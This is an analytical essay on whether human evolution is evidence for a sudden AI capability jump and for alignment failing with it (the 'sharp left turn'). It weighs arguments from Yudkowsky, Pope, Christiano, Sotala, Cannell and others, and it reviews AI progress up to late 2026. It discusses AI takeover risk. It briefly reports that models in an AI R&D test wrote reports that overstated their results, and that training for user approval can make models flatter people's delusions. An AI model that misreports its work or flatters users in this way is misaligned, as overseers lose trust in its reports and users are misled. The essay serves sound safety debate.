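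The most careful version of this argument is in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where Yudkowsky considers what can be inferred from brain size. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, but he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, he argues, so if a bigger brain had been enough, humans would have evolved from early hominids much faster.

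The growth in brain size is still informative. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain, which would free energy for other uses such as the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total. Yudkowsky concludes that the path to human intelligence did not require exponentially more computing power for each gain, though he admits that very little can be inferred from this evidence about the size of the returns.

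He also repeats his 2008 argument that evolution's steady progress with hominid brains suggests a self-improving AI would advance very quickly. But he now adds that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger during hominid history. That weakens the inference, because under growing selection pressure, steady progress could have occurred even if each step was harder than the last.

Hanson, commenting on *Surprised by Brains*, pointed to how innovations spread. Early humans had no way to give a useful brain mutation to chimpanzees, so only their own descendants benefited. People can copy each other's inventions, and this has limited how far any group gets ahead. Yudkowsky answered that a person couldn't simply install an AI's improved algorithms in their own brain. That is true, but other AI developers can copy the algorithms, and the best freely available models are only some months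 behind the leaders. So even if AI abilities jump, one project may not have them to itself for long.

### Soares's sharp left turn

In 2022 Soares combined a claim about capabilities with one about alignment, and called the combination the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI will generalise well enough to master fields such as physics, biotechnology and psychology, mostly without specific training in them. Humans went to the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, because the general abilities that evolution had given them for other purposes were enough. Soares also thinks the alignment that developers saw in training will turn out to be shallow and will fail at about the same time as the AI's capabilities generalise.

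Once people could invent things, their capabilities grew far too fast for natural selection to keep up with or correct. Soares expects a trained AI's capabilities to outpace gradient descent in a similar way. He therefore treats evolution as weak because it was too slow to keep up with the humans it produced, but his argument also relies on the claim that human goals diverged from genetic fitness.

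The hypothesis of a sharp left turn is hard to test, because developers would see years of steady progress and good behaviour whether or not one was coming. This makes the human precedent unusually important, since it is the main evidence that such turns happen.

### Whether evolution was selecting for technology

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already offered a different explanation of the human jump. Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor in arguing that AI progress will be gradual. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to pass on culture. Those abilities did little for a chimpanzee's survival, so easy improvements to them could go unused for millions of years. When hominids began to live in ways that made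 those abilities useful, selection quickly produced the improvements.

If a breeder has selected dogs only for their coats, the first attempt to breed them for speed will probably produce impressive results, but those results are weak evidence of how quickly someone could improve greyhounds, which are already bred for speed. Christiano thinks AI is like the greyhounds, because developers have been trying to make it useful all along. He also points out that humans are better than chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for, but by a much less dramatic margin.

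This claim is about how steady evolution's target was, and Yudkowsky's remark that selection for intelligence was getting stronger fits it fairly well. But hominid brains grew for millions of years before farming began, so selection must have long favored some kind of thinking. Christiano can accept this, because he needs only the narrower claim that abilities useful for technology were a small part of what selection favored.

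AI developers don't aim perfectly at useful abilities either. Training on text rewards prediction, and abilities such as GPT-3's arithmetic were by-products. Models may have other abilities that nobody has thought to test. But companies constantly measure how well their models write code and do research, so they would find an easy improvement much sooner than natural selection did. If Christiano's explanation is right, surprises are still possible, but a neglected improvement as large as the one in hominids is much less likely.

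### Learning that died with the learner

Pope explains the jump without any sudden improvement in brains. He starts by comparing how often brains and genomes change. If a brain makes two small updates a second, and a generation lasts 20 years, then each person gets

2 updates per second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates per generation

while the species' genes get one round of selection. For most animals, nearly all of those billion updates were useless to later generations. Each animal learned throughout its life and then died, and its young had to start again with slightly different genes.

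Culture let people keep some of what they had learned. If only one part in 10,000 lasts, and one brain update adds as much information as one generation of selection, then culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Pope thinks this estimate is conservative, since a brain probably learns more from one update than selection gains in one generation. Culture would still be about 200 times faster if each brain update gained only one bit and selection could gain 600 bits per generation, the generous theoretical figure for humans.

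On this account, ancestral brains improved smoothly, but the improvement made little difference to what the species could do until knowledge began to accumulate. After that, it mattered hugely. Pope argues that evolution had left a billionfold gap between how much animals learned and how much their species kept, and that any process that got around this gap would produce a sudden jump in capabilities.

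He sees no comparable gap in AI training. A developer who imitated evolution would train a model for a billion steps, delete it, make a tiny change to its starting design and train the next one from scratch. Researchers have tried milder forms of two-level training and found that they waste computation. One well-known method used between 10 and 40 times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer one, and later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner level. Developers normally make a capable model by putting most of the computation into a single large run and keeping the result.

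Companies usually train each new model from scratch, which discards the computation spent on earlier ones. Pope replies that new models use so much more computation that the loss hardly matters. If each year's largest run is five times the size of the previous year's, all the earlier runs together come to 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 and so on, or a quarter of the latest one. Recovering everything the earlier models had learned would be like having 25% more computation, which is far less than a factor of a billion.

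Pope compares learning from evolution to learning from a car company run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because their hubcaps are landmines. Other manufacturers may have safety problems, but the clowns' cars are no evidence of that. He says that to repeat the jump in human capabilities for the same reasons, developers would have to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

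Yudkowsky had considered much of this argument ten years earlier. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asks how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from better brains and how much from larger populations that can share knowledge. If sharing knowledge is a threshold humans have already crossed, the gain from it may have been one-time. He points out that a thousand people who pass on 1% of what they learn might outcompete a hundred million who pass on nothing, while going from 1% to 99% might help much less.

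He replies that chimpanzees with a way to transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still never understand linear algebra, so culture can't be the whole explanation. He adds that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech, which is odd if the big gain came from crossing the first threshold. His last reply is that humans may be barely over the threshold compared with AIs that can copy themselves and share thoughts. This is the hardest for Pope to answer. By Pope's own illustrative figure, humanity still loses 99.99% of what each generation learns, so an AI that could keep and share everything its copies learned would have plenty of room to improve on human culture.

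### What animals passed on

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks Pope has the biology wrong. Animals have many ways to pass things to their young without genes. They teach and imitate, they pass on helpful microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. About a tenth of the neurons in some areas of monkeys' brains respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another animal do the same thing, which suggests that monkeys have a lot of machinery for learning by watching. Kulveit asks why animals left the benefit unused for so long if passing on what a brain had learned was so valuable and they already had the means.

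By Pope's arithmetic, if a brain makes 1.2 billion updates per generation, a species that kept just one part in 10 million of what it learned would advance 120 times faster through culture than through genes. Yet chimpanzees learn some skills from each other and have had no technological revolution. A reader who defended Pope suggested a better version of his claim, that animals pass on knowledge but it doesn't improve from one generation to the next. A young animal can copy what its mother does without learning why it works, so it has little to build on.

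This seems right and preserves most of Pope's account, but it changes the explanation, because knowledge now has to grow as well as be passed on. Pope's numbers don't show why it began to grow in humans when it did.

Kulveit suggests that the important event may have been the start of cultural evolution, when ideas began to spread and compete. An idea spreads if each person who has it passes it to more than one other person on average, and dies out if the average is below one. If 100 people know a skill and each passes it to an average of 0.9 people in the next generation, about 12 people will know it after 20 generations. With an average of 1.1, about 670 will. A small change in teaching ability could therefore have an enormous effect if it raised the average above one. Ideas that spread could then lead to others, such as cooking with fire, trade and complex language.

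Or people may have had the capacity for culture long before they found the right content for it. Kulveit imagines a world in which reciting one particular string of 128 bits gives a human ancestor magical powers. Our ancestors could already have remembered and recited the string, so progress would be very sudden once somebody found it. He argues that nobody knows whether real history was more like this or more like Pope's account. Kulveit thinks Pope's conclusion fails because it depends on understanding what caused the jump.

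He also disputes the claim that AI has no untapped gap. If you taught GPT-4 something in one conversation, it wouldn't retain it in the next. Models don't always lose what they learn in use now, because developers can give them notes from earlier sessions and train on some of what they write. But the forgetting that remains is still closer to the loss Pope describes in animals than anything in his picture of a single large training run is. A reliable way to combine what millions of copies learned would be valuable, though nobody knows whether it would bring a sudden jump or just another year of fast progress.

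### Other routes to a sudden rise

Pope allows that AI could advance suddenly in two ways. It could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time it contributes more than people do. It could also look for training data that gives it useful new abilities. To get better at biotechnology, for example, an AI might run and analyse experiments much faster than human scientists.

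He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human jump, since neither would introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Developers can also run experiments on early versions of both. He expects most alignment methods to keep working, because they have already done so through many human improvements to AI. A company that changes its network architecture may have to adjust its methods for training on human feedback, but it doesn't have to reinvent them. He is more worried about AIs that choose their own training data, since a model's values depend much more on its data than on its architecture.

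Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objects that these two routes look very much like culture. AIs that help to train other AIs resemble people working out how to teach people, and AIs that collect data for their successors resemble adults preparing lessons for children. He also sees no reason why the inner process must have a billion times as much optimisation as the outer one, because he thinks it only has to be better at the things that matter.

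He thinks the result would be abrupt enough for most purposes. Humans had culture for tens of thousands of years before farming, farming for millennia before industry, and industry for centuries before computers. If mostly automated AI research produced something vastly more intelligent than humans within a few years or months, it would be little comfort that the mechanism was different. Pope answered that a sharp left turn requires alignment to fail as well as capabilities to rise fast. The distinction is fair, because someone could believe in rapid progress for Pope's reasons and still doubt Soares's hypothesis.

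### How much one jump proves

Mowshowitz argues more generally that human history must be at least some evidence for a sharp left turn, because a different history would have been evidence against one. If civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, with steady gains throughout, and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, anyone worried about AI would have found this reassuring.

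Pope replied in the comments below Mowshowitz's response. The two of them disagree about one number in Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(jump | general tendency) / P(jump | no general tendency)

The "general tendency" is for inner processes to outrun outer ones suddenly, in AI as well as in evolution. If it exists, the jump in human capabilities was likely. Pope thinks Soares treats the jump as very unlikely otherwise, which would make it strong evidence for the tendency. But Pope thinks the jump was practically certain either way, because so much of what individuals learned used to be lost when they died. On his view, the likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the jump doesn't change the odds that the tendency exists.

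Both of them reason correctly from what they assume, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much you trust Pope's explanation. Suppose you are 70% confident in it, and that if it is wrong, the jump had a 10% chance of happening without a general tendency. The jump's probability without the tendency is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, and the odds of a general tendency rise by a factor of about 1.4. If Kulveit's objections reduce your confidence to 30%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7. These figures are invented, but they suggest that "no evidence" is too strong unless Pope's explanation is nearly certain, and that the human jump, which is only one case, is far from strong evidence unless his explanation is almost certainly wrong.

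Byrnes thinks much of this dispute comes from people having different kinds of AI in mind. His comment on Pope's essay, which Mowshowitz discusses, was about autonomous learning. People worked out science for themselves, and DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. The language models of 2023 couldn't learn this way, but Byrnes expected later systems to.

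In a long review of the dispute in January 2025, Byrnes wrote that open-ended progress requires generating new possibilities, selecting the good ones, and building on them. Evolution does this with genes, and people do it with ideas. A language model trained on human writing mostly inherits ideas that people have already selected. Optimists reasonably expect such models to stay aligned on new tasks, because the models have learned human judgements along with human skills. Soares and Yudkowsky are worried about a system that carries out the whole process itself and ends up with knowledge and options that nobody gave it. Byrnes agrees that evolution is not a very good model of AI training, but he thinks this worry can be justified without it.

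Pope thought autonomous learning works only where an AI is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. In chess, the rules determine who has won, and in mathematics, a computer can check a proof line by line. It is usually much harder to tell which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better, so he expected self-improvement to be slower in those areas.

AI's success in mathematics fits this well. In October 2026, Anthropic published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Language models in 2023 were nowhere near this kind of autonomous learning. Mathematics is also one of the areas where answers are easiest to check.

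Training methods have also changed since Pope wrote his essay. Companies now have models reason at great length about hard problems and reward them for the right answer. One reader of the essay asked whether this was getting close to how evolution works, with a great deal of inner activity for each outer correction. Another pointed out two differences. Gradient descent can adjust the model based on the reasoning it wrote, whereas natural selection can't act directly on an animal's thoughts. The model also keeps whatever it has learned about human values, because it doesn't start from nothing each time. These differences are real, but it is harder than it was in 2023 to say that nobody would train an AI this way.

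### AI progress up to late 2026

If Christiano and Pope are right, AI's measured capabilities should have risen fairly steadily so far. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour for the best model. At that rate, it would reach about seven hours after another 20 months. Models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has kept to the earlier trend or been somewhat faster.

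Progress can look much more sudden in test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, the best model in January 2025 scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools. But if a test's questions are all about equally hard, steady improvement will produce a steep rise in scores, because a model that is slightly too weak fails nearly all of them and a slightly stronger one passes most. The speed of progress also surprised people who were following it closely. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), recalls predicting that models would reach 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. This is evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace, but not, by itself, that progress jumped.

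None of this resembles the human jump yet. This counts somewhat in favour of Christiano and Pope, but not decisively, since Soares's hypothesis is about what happens after an AI crosses some threshold. AI's contribution to AI research is a better place to look for early signs, because both Yudkowsky and Pope expect a feedback loop to start there.

In 2008, Yudkowsky gave two examples of self-improvement loops that stopped. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and it can be run on itself. Suppose this makes it 20% faster, and the extra speed lets it find a little more to improve. If each gain is a fifth of the one before, the gains are 20%, 4%, 0.8% and so on, and they add up to no more than 25%. EURISKO, an AI program from the 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules and even the rules it used for rewriting them. It won a war-game championship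 and then ran out of useful changes to make. Such a loop takes off only if each improvement leads to at least as much further improvement.

AI now does a large share of the practical work in AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the code its staff contributed in September 2026. The company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

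AI has done much worse at inventing new methods. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention. This was a single problem, and models are improving quickly, but the results suggest that AI is much further along in engineering than in developing new ideas.

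The mixture fits poorly with one of Yudkowsky's predictions. In 2013 he expected a self-improving AI either to get stuck unless people helped it or to break through into very rapid growth. He thought some AIs would fall in between, making steady but unspectacular progress on themselves, but that this middle range could be narrow. AI has now been speeding up AI research for some time without getting stuck or setting off very rapid growth. This isn't a clean test, because his prediction was about an AI working without outside help, and people still supervise Claude and choose most of its goals. But it does mean that AI can contribute a great deal to its own development well before it can continue alone, which gives developers more time to study the process than a sudden breakthrough would.

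The speed of research depends on how long the remaining human work takes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. AI's share of the work could therefore grow smoothly while the speed of research rose abruptly near the end. Pope allowed for this kind of rise, and Mowshowitz thought it was sharp enough. If the last few per cent are the kind of invention that the models failed at in Epoch's test, they may take much longer to automate than the coding did.

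## Human motives: whether selection instilled its own target

Hardly anyone doubts that human capabilities increased rapidly, whatever the cause. Soares's sharp left turn argument also depends on human goals having diverged from what selection had favoured. Several critics doubt that they diverged, either because they think selection never had a single target or because they think humans still achieve what it favoured.

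### The argument in its fullest form

Animals act on appetites and habits that left their ancestors with many descendants, rather than trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides made this point in 1992 by calling organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". In a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they write that natural selection "cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation" and tailor its behaviour to that situation.

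Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) uses taste buds as its example. When sugar and fat were scarce, people who liked them left more children, and over thousands of generations the preference spread to everyone. A taste bud detects certain molecules and makes its owner want more of the same food. Nothing in it refers to reproduction, so it works the same way when chocolate is cheap and plentiful, even though eating more may eventually lead to fewer dates and fewer children. If taste buds did aim at fitness, people living on cheeseburgers would start to find lettuce delicious. Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which won't change shape to fit a flat-head screw, because its purpose existed only in the designer's mind.

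Two days later, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, he asked why selection hadn't built in the goal of genetic fitness itself. He thinks a creature with that goal is possible in principle. It wouldn't need to enjoy food, because it would know that starving prevents reproduction, and it wouldn't need a separate drive to explore if it knew that exploring is usually useful. It would give up sweets as soon as they became harmful and have no interest in sex with contraception.

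But this creature would need to know a great deal about what causes reproductive success. Biologists have understood the main causes for only a few decades, and Yudkowsky expects that anything trying to maximise its fitness without that knowledge would fail badly. An animal pursuing short-range rewards doesn't need this knowledge. If it eats sugary food in autumn, it stores fat, survives the winter and mates in spring, but its brain only has to work out how to get the next apple. Planning for those rewards was also a much smaller change for hominids than rebuilding their motives around fitness would have been.

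In the same essay, Yudkowsky calls evolution's focus on genetic fitness "monomaniacal". No quality counts, even survival, unless it adds to reproduction, and steel skin would be useless to an animal if it reduced its reproductive capacity by 1%. He treats selection as strong in the sense that it applied a single simple test to every one of our ancestors for as long as there has been life, which amounts to a great deal of total search with an unchanging target. He also complains there that selection could neither learn quickly nor control brains directly.

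Fifteen years later, *AGI Ruin* drew two warnings about AI from this history. In point 16, Yudkowsky argues that training hard on an exact loss function doesn't give the AI an internal goal of optimizing that function. He reasons that a search settles on the first designs that do well in training, and that it finds a creature with useful appetites long before one that understands what the appetites are for.

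In point 15, Yudkowsky describes a human "takeoff" of about 50,000 years and notes that people didn't abandon genetic fitness when they started farming, some 40,000 years into it. They did so very late, during a short burst of technology that included contraception, when they were also reflecting on themselves more and absorbing more from their culture. Many things that had kept human behaviour in line with fitness failed at about the same time. If AI follows this pattern, years of good behaviour will be a poor guide to how it behaves after a sharp rise in capability.

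Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts more weight on unpredictability. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who study early humans and work out that they crave fat, sugar and salt. The aliens wouldn't predict ice cream, because bear fat with honey and salt flakes would fit the evidence at least as well. They also wouldn't predict sucralose, which people enjoy for its sweetness though it provides no energy. In a passage quoted by Hanson (2025) in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the book warns that the link between an AI's training and its eventual concerns would be "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle".

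### Whether selection had one steady target

Sotala objects that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself the thing selected. This is easiest to see when a person does the selecting. Sotala imagines breeding moths for light wings. In one generation, the copies of a gene for light wings go from 120 to 5,400, giving it a fitness of 5,400/120 = 45, while the copies of a gene for dark wings go from 80 to 2,600, giving it a fitness of 32.5. It would be odd to say that he was breeding moths for fitness, since whatever colour he picked would have had the higher fitness. The equations are the same if hungry birds do the selecting.

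In nature, the favoured trait can reverse. Bacteria that make a poison and its antidote do well while they are rare, because they kill their competitors. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that stop making it. When the poison has gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, and when no bacteria have the antidote, selection favours making the poison again. Selection can also leave a whole species worse off. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, but once all the bushes have become trees, they shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

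A reader who defended the missed-target argument accepted all these facts but disputed what they mean. A breeder can choose a wing colour at random, but in the wild the favoured colour depends on which moths survive and reproduce. Reproduction therefore explains why the favoured colour changed, but colour doesn't explain why reproduction matters. The same reader pointed out that shifting targets are common in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding good results. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against versions of itself, a tactic that beat weak opponents could earn rewards early on and stop earning them once the opponents had learned to counter it, even though, on this reader's view, the program's goal stayed constant.

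Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria are like a program rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. I think this comparison fails because the bacteria that spread at each stage were the ones that left more descendants, even though the way to do so changed.

Sotala's better argument contrasts animals with AlphaGo, which could aim at winning from the start because its training always pushed it towards positions in which it had won. No animal could aim at genetic fitness in this way. Fitness was a steady target, but for nearly all of history no brain could represent it, so selection could only reward the things that led to it.

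### How much pressure there was to want fitness

Natural selection can consistently favor people who leave more descendants without putting consistent pressure on what people want. Biologists worked out inclusive fitness in the 1960s, two or three generations ago, and selection does almost nothing in that time. A gene with a 1% advantage needs 69,000 years to spread through a population of a million, which is longer than the entire human takeoff Yudkowsky describes.

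A LessWrong commenter noticed a gap in this defense of selection. People don't need modern biology to want grandchildren. Anyone who could plan for the future could have had the idea, and wanting as many grandchildren as possible would track genetic fitness far better than a mixture of tastes for food, sex and status does. Yet the commenter's own desires for comfort, challenge and status almost always outweigh any that involve descendants, and most people would probably say the same. A gene with a 3% fitness advantage could have become universal in about 23,000 years, so selection had time to make grandchildren everyone's strongest desire if that desire had provided such an advantage.

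Wanting fitness for its own sake may have given our ancestors no advantage. Another reader argued that a person who calculated how each action would affect their fitness would have done worse for most of human evolution, because such calculations use energy and are easy to get wrong. Someone who ate because they were hungry did at least as well as someone who ate for the sake of future grandchildren. If so, selection acted strongly on our ancestors' behaviour but only weakly on their ultimate motives, or even selected against wanting fitness for its own sake.

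This undermines the view that natural selection strongly favored humans who wanted fitness, yet failed to produce them. It weakens the warning about AI less, because the same tie could occur in training. If an AI that wants what its developers want and an AI that wants something else behave identically on every training task, training will not favor the first, however long it runs. The warning depends on how often such ties occur, and we can learn little about that from the strength of natural selection.

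### Whether humans missed the target

Sotala thinks contraception is a poor example of humans departing from what selection favored. People have always limited their families, by infanticide and neglect when they had no better method. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, tend to have small families, while farmers, who can put children to work, have large ones. On his account, selection gave people a way of weighing children against other things, and the result depends on their conditions. Hanson has suggested that wealth is making modern people more like foragers. If that is right, today's small families come from that same weighing working normally.

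Sotala adds that a desire for sex was never enough by itself, because babies die if nobody looks after them. People also want to have children and protect them, and both desires are still common.

The reader who had brought up AlphaGo agreed that people still have the desires their ancestors had. The missed-target argument requires only that these old desires produce new behaviour. For nearly all of history, nobody could do anything to wipe out a disease. Then, within a few lifetimes, people learned to manufacture vaccines, set up international bodies and eradicated smallpox. They did it out of curiosity, altruism and fear of death, which are all ancient. When people desire an end and have to work out the means, their behaviour can change greatly as soon as better means appear. Doomimir, the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, sees this in parental love, which has less and less to do with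 genetic fitness as parents find more ways to make their children's lives go well.

After this exchange, Sotala accepted that nobody can assume an AI's behaviour will stay on target when conditions change. He still denied that human behaviour has strayed unrecognisably far from what evolution selected for, since most people want children and many go to great lengths to have them.

Jacob Cannell went much further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He thinks an optimiser should be judged by its score, and he puts humanity's score at over 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. He considers whether people consciously aim at fitness a design detail. If intelligence usually made a species lose interest in breeding, he would expect to find the remains of other species that had become intelligent and died out, such as intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that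 had built cities.

The missing ruins are poor evidence, since the most likely explanation is that no other species ever built a city. Cannell's main claim, that humans have been good for human genes, is harder to dismiss. A commenter, TekhneMakre, objected that Cannell used the wrong measure of success. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. A gene could give its carriers 2% more children than their neighbours, but leave everybody with 10% fewer children once the whole species carries it. Carriers would always have more children than non-carriers, so the gene would take over while the population shrank.

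Another reader replied that, under this definition, a gene would be a success even if it became universal by cutting a population from a million to ten. Cannell thought that competition between groups and between species also mattered, and that it tended to remove such genes. TekhneMakre answered that nearly all selection happens within a species, and that anyone who picks an extreme result of a search and calls it the goal will never find that the search failed.

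TekhneMakre is right about how selection works, but relative frequency can't show that humanity as a whole has failed either, because the rival versions of a gene always add up to 100% of the population, whether that population is ten people or eight billion. It can show whether individuals spread their genes as far as they could, and they plainly don't. Cannell instead measures the outcome for the genes, which so far has been very good. That is a fair measure to use, since people worried about AI care mainly about outcomes.

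His answer could still change. One of his readers put the world average at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable, and expected groups with larger families to make up a growing share of humanity. Another replied that the people with the most freedom to choose are having the fewest children, and that culture changes too fast for selection to correct this. The arithmetic supports the reply. If 1% of people carry a gene that gives them 10% more children than everyone else, the gene will take about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to reach half the population.

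People might also give up their genes altogether if they had a better option, such as one critic's example of uploading, in which people would copy their minds into computers and live on without DNA. Many people who love their children would presumably take them along and feel that nothing important had been lost. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares hopes nobody disputes that people regularly trade fitness for other things they value. He admits that his other claim is more open to argument, namely that the future would not be especially good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness.

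Cannell says that pessimists argue in a circle if they count humanity's future extinction by AI as evidence of evolution's failure. One reader thought Cannell's own argument was circular, because it treats humanity's success as settled when the danger may still be ahead. Both complaints are reasonable. The population figures cover a period in which people had few ways to pursue their other desires that would reduce the spread of their genes, and nobody knows what they will choose when they have many more.

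The argument continued in an October 2023 dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, where Cannell accepted that his comparison between whole populations breaks down if a single AI suddenly takes over. He likened that case to one medieval person gaining magical power over the world. He gave a 50% to 90% chance that such a person would still produce a reasonably good result for human genes, and agreed that the equivalent odds for AI would mean a high risk of disaster. He expects power to be spread among many AIs, each at least slightly on humanity's side, so that their other aims cancel out.

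Aims cancel out only if they differ. Birth rates have fallen in many countries at once because people have the same desires and have gained the same new options. AIs trained by similar methods on similar data could easily make the same mistakes.

### Sub-goals that people still pursue

Much of this disagreement comes from asking only whether people pursue fitness. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, divides the problem in two, asking how well selection broke fitness down into simpler goals and how faithfully people pursue those goals today. The list of goals comes from a 2010 paper in psychology, and dynomight made up a score out of ten for each:

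| Goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Status and esteem | 10 |
| Food, warmth and other physical needs | 9.5 |
| Protecting oneself | 9 |
| Finding a partner | 8 |
| Keeping a partner | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |
| Friends and family | 6 |

The scores average 8.2. They are guesses, but it is hard to argue that modern people have lost interest in food or status. One could, however, choose the goals to fit the result. Modern people are also very keen on short videos, for example, but that would not count as a success for natural selection. Dynomight tries to avoid cherry-picking by including only lasting goals that would have helped people reproduce in the distant past.

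Selection did much worse at instilling goals that would keep serving fitness. Someone who wanted to spread their genes today would put all their effort into donating sperm or eggs. One Dutch man may have fathered a thousand children this way, and almost nobody envies him. None of the seven goals on the old list makes people want to do this, so even someone who pursued them all perfectly would miss the best way to spread their genes today.

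This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that an outer process can instil goals that last through enormous changes in circumstances, which is more than the contraception example would lead anyone to expect. But an AI that stayed faithful to its sub-goals could still do something its developers would hate if those sub-goals stopped leading to what the developers wanted. Sotala is more hopeful because he imagines an AI trained only on human values, with no rival desires. Developers rarely train for just one thing, though. They also want a model that users enjoy talking to, and *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* observes that this can lead the model to flatter people whose delusions it ought to question.

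### Whether a weak optimiser's failure counts

Even if natural selection failed to instil its target in humans, the failure may reflect the limits of selection more than those of optimisers in general. A LessWrong user argued that humans escaped selection's control because it acts only on genomes and was too weak to control their thinking. Gradient descent adjusts a network directly, so an AI might not escape its control until the AI was vastly more capable than people.

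Someone replied that this misunderstands the failure. Humans behaved as selection favoured in the conditions that shaped them, and stopped when those conditions changed. The problem was how their motives carried over to new situations, and finer control during training doesn't obviously help with that. In a world without artificial sweeteners, a creature that wants sweetness and a creature that wants energy eat the same fruit. An outer process that selects on what they eat would favour both equally, even if it could adjust every connection in their brains.

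The reply is sound but incomplete, because *Thou Art Godshatter* also attributes the failure to selection's weakness, since selection couldn't rebuild a mind from scratch when planning appeared. The cause matters for AI. If selection failed because it was a weak designer, a better one might succeed, but if its test cases didn't separate the goal from its substitutes, a better designer with the same test cases could fail in the same way.

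Human desires offer some evidence for the second explanation. In the ancestral world, sex very often failed to lead to surviving children, because so many babies died, and people evolved strong desires to look after children as well as to have sex. Sweet food almost always supplied energy, and people are happy to drink diet cola. Similarly, one of dynomight's readers noticed that most people would gladly eat a sweet with no calories, but find the idea of taking a pill to get the feelings of parenthood without a child deeply wrong. Some birds, by contrast, will neglect their own eggs to sit on a huge fake one. So selection seems to have been able to correct a motive when the old one regularly failed to lead to surviving offspring. This is only a rough pattern, and such patterns are easy to find after the fact, but it suggests that the choice of test cases mattered more than the strength of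 the optimiser.

Unlike natural selection, AI developers can choose their test cases. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training to dog breeding instead, where people control both the surroundings and the rewards. After ten thousand years with humans, dogs have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and respond to human faces with a surge of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Christiano similarly thinks that if careful people continuously bred animals for friendliness, it would plausibly keep working until the animals were far beyond current human abilities.

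Dogs are a better precedent than wild animals for selection toward a deliberately chosen target, but they have never had the power to remake the world. The essay itself imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with more devoted owners. Those dogs would be acting on the same affection that breeders selected for.

Choosing good test cases also requires some idea of where the substitutes will diverge from the goal, so the book's claim about unpredictability matters. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the book barely justifies that claim. Hanson thinks the argument proves too much, since it would apply to any descendants whose wants change, including human ones. Falk Lieder, commenting on Hanson's essay, argued that people could have predicted ice cream and contraception, because any creature with limited brainpower will detect success by checking a few features and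 respond to new things that share them. If so, developers could look for an AI's equivalents in advance. Erich Grunewald answered that Lieder's explanation works for ice cream but not for peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasteries.

One reader of the book ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes and found it surprisingly good. Another then pointed out that if people prefer it and eat ice cream only because it is easier to get, they would switch to bear fat as they became more powerful. In that case, the aliens' simple prediction would become more accurate over time, which is the opposite of what the book expects. One person's reaction doesn't establish what people prefer, but the reasoning is fair. Lieder's principle seems good enough for developers to know what kinds of failure to look for, but Grunewald's examples are a good reason to doubt that they would find them all.

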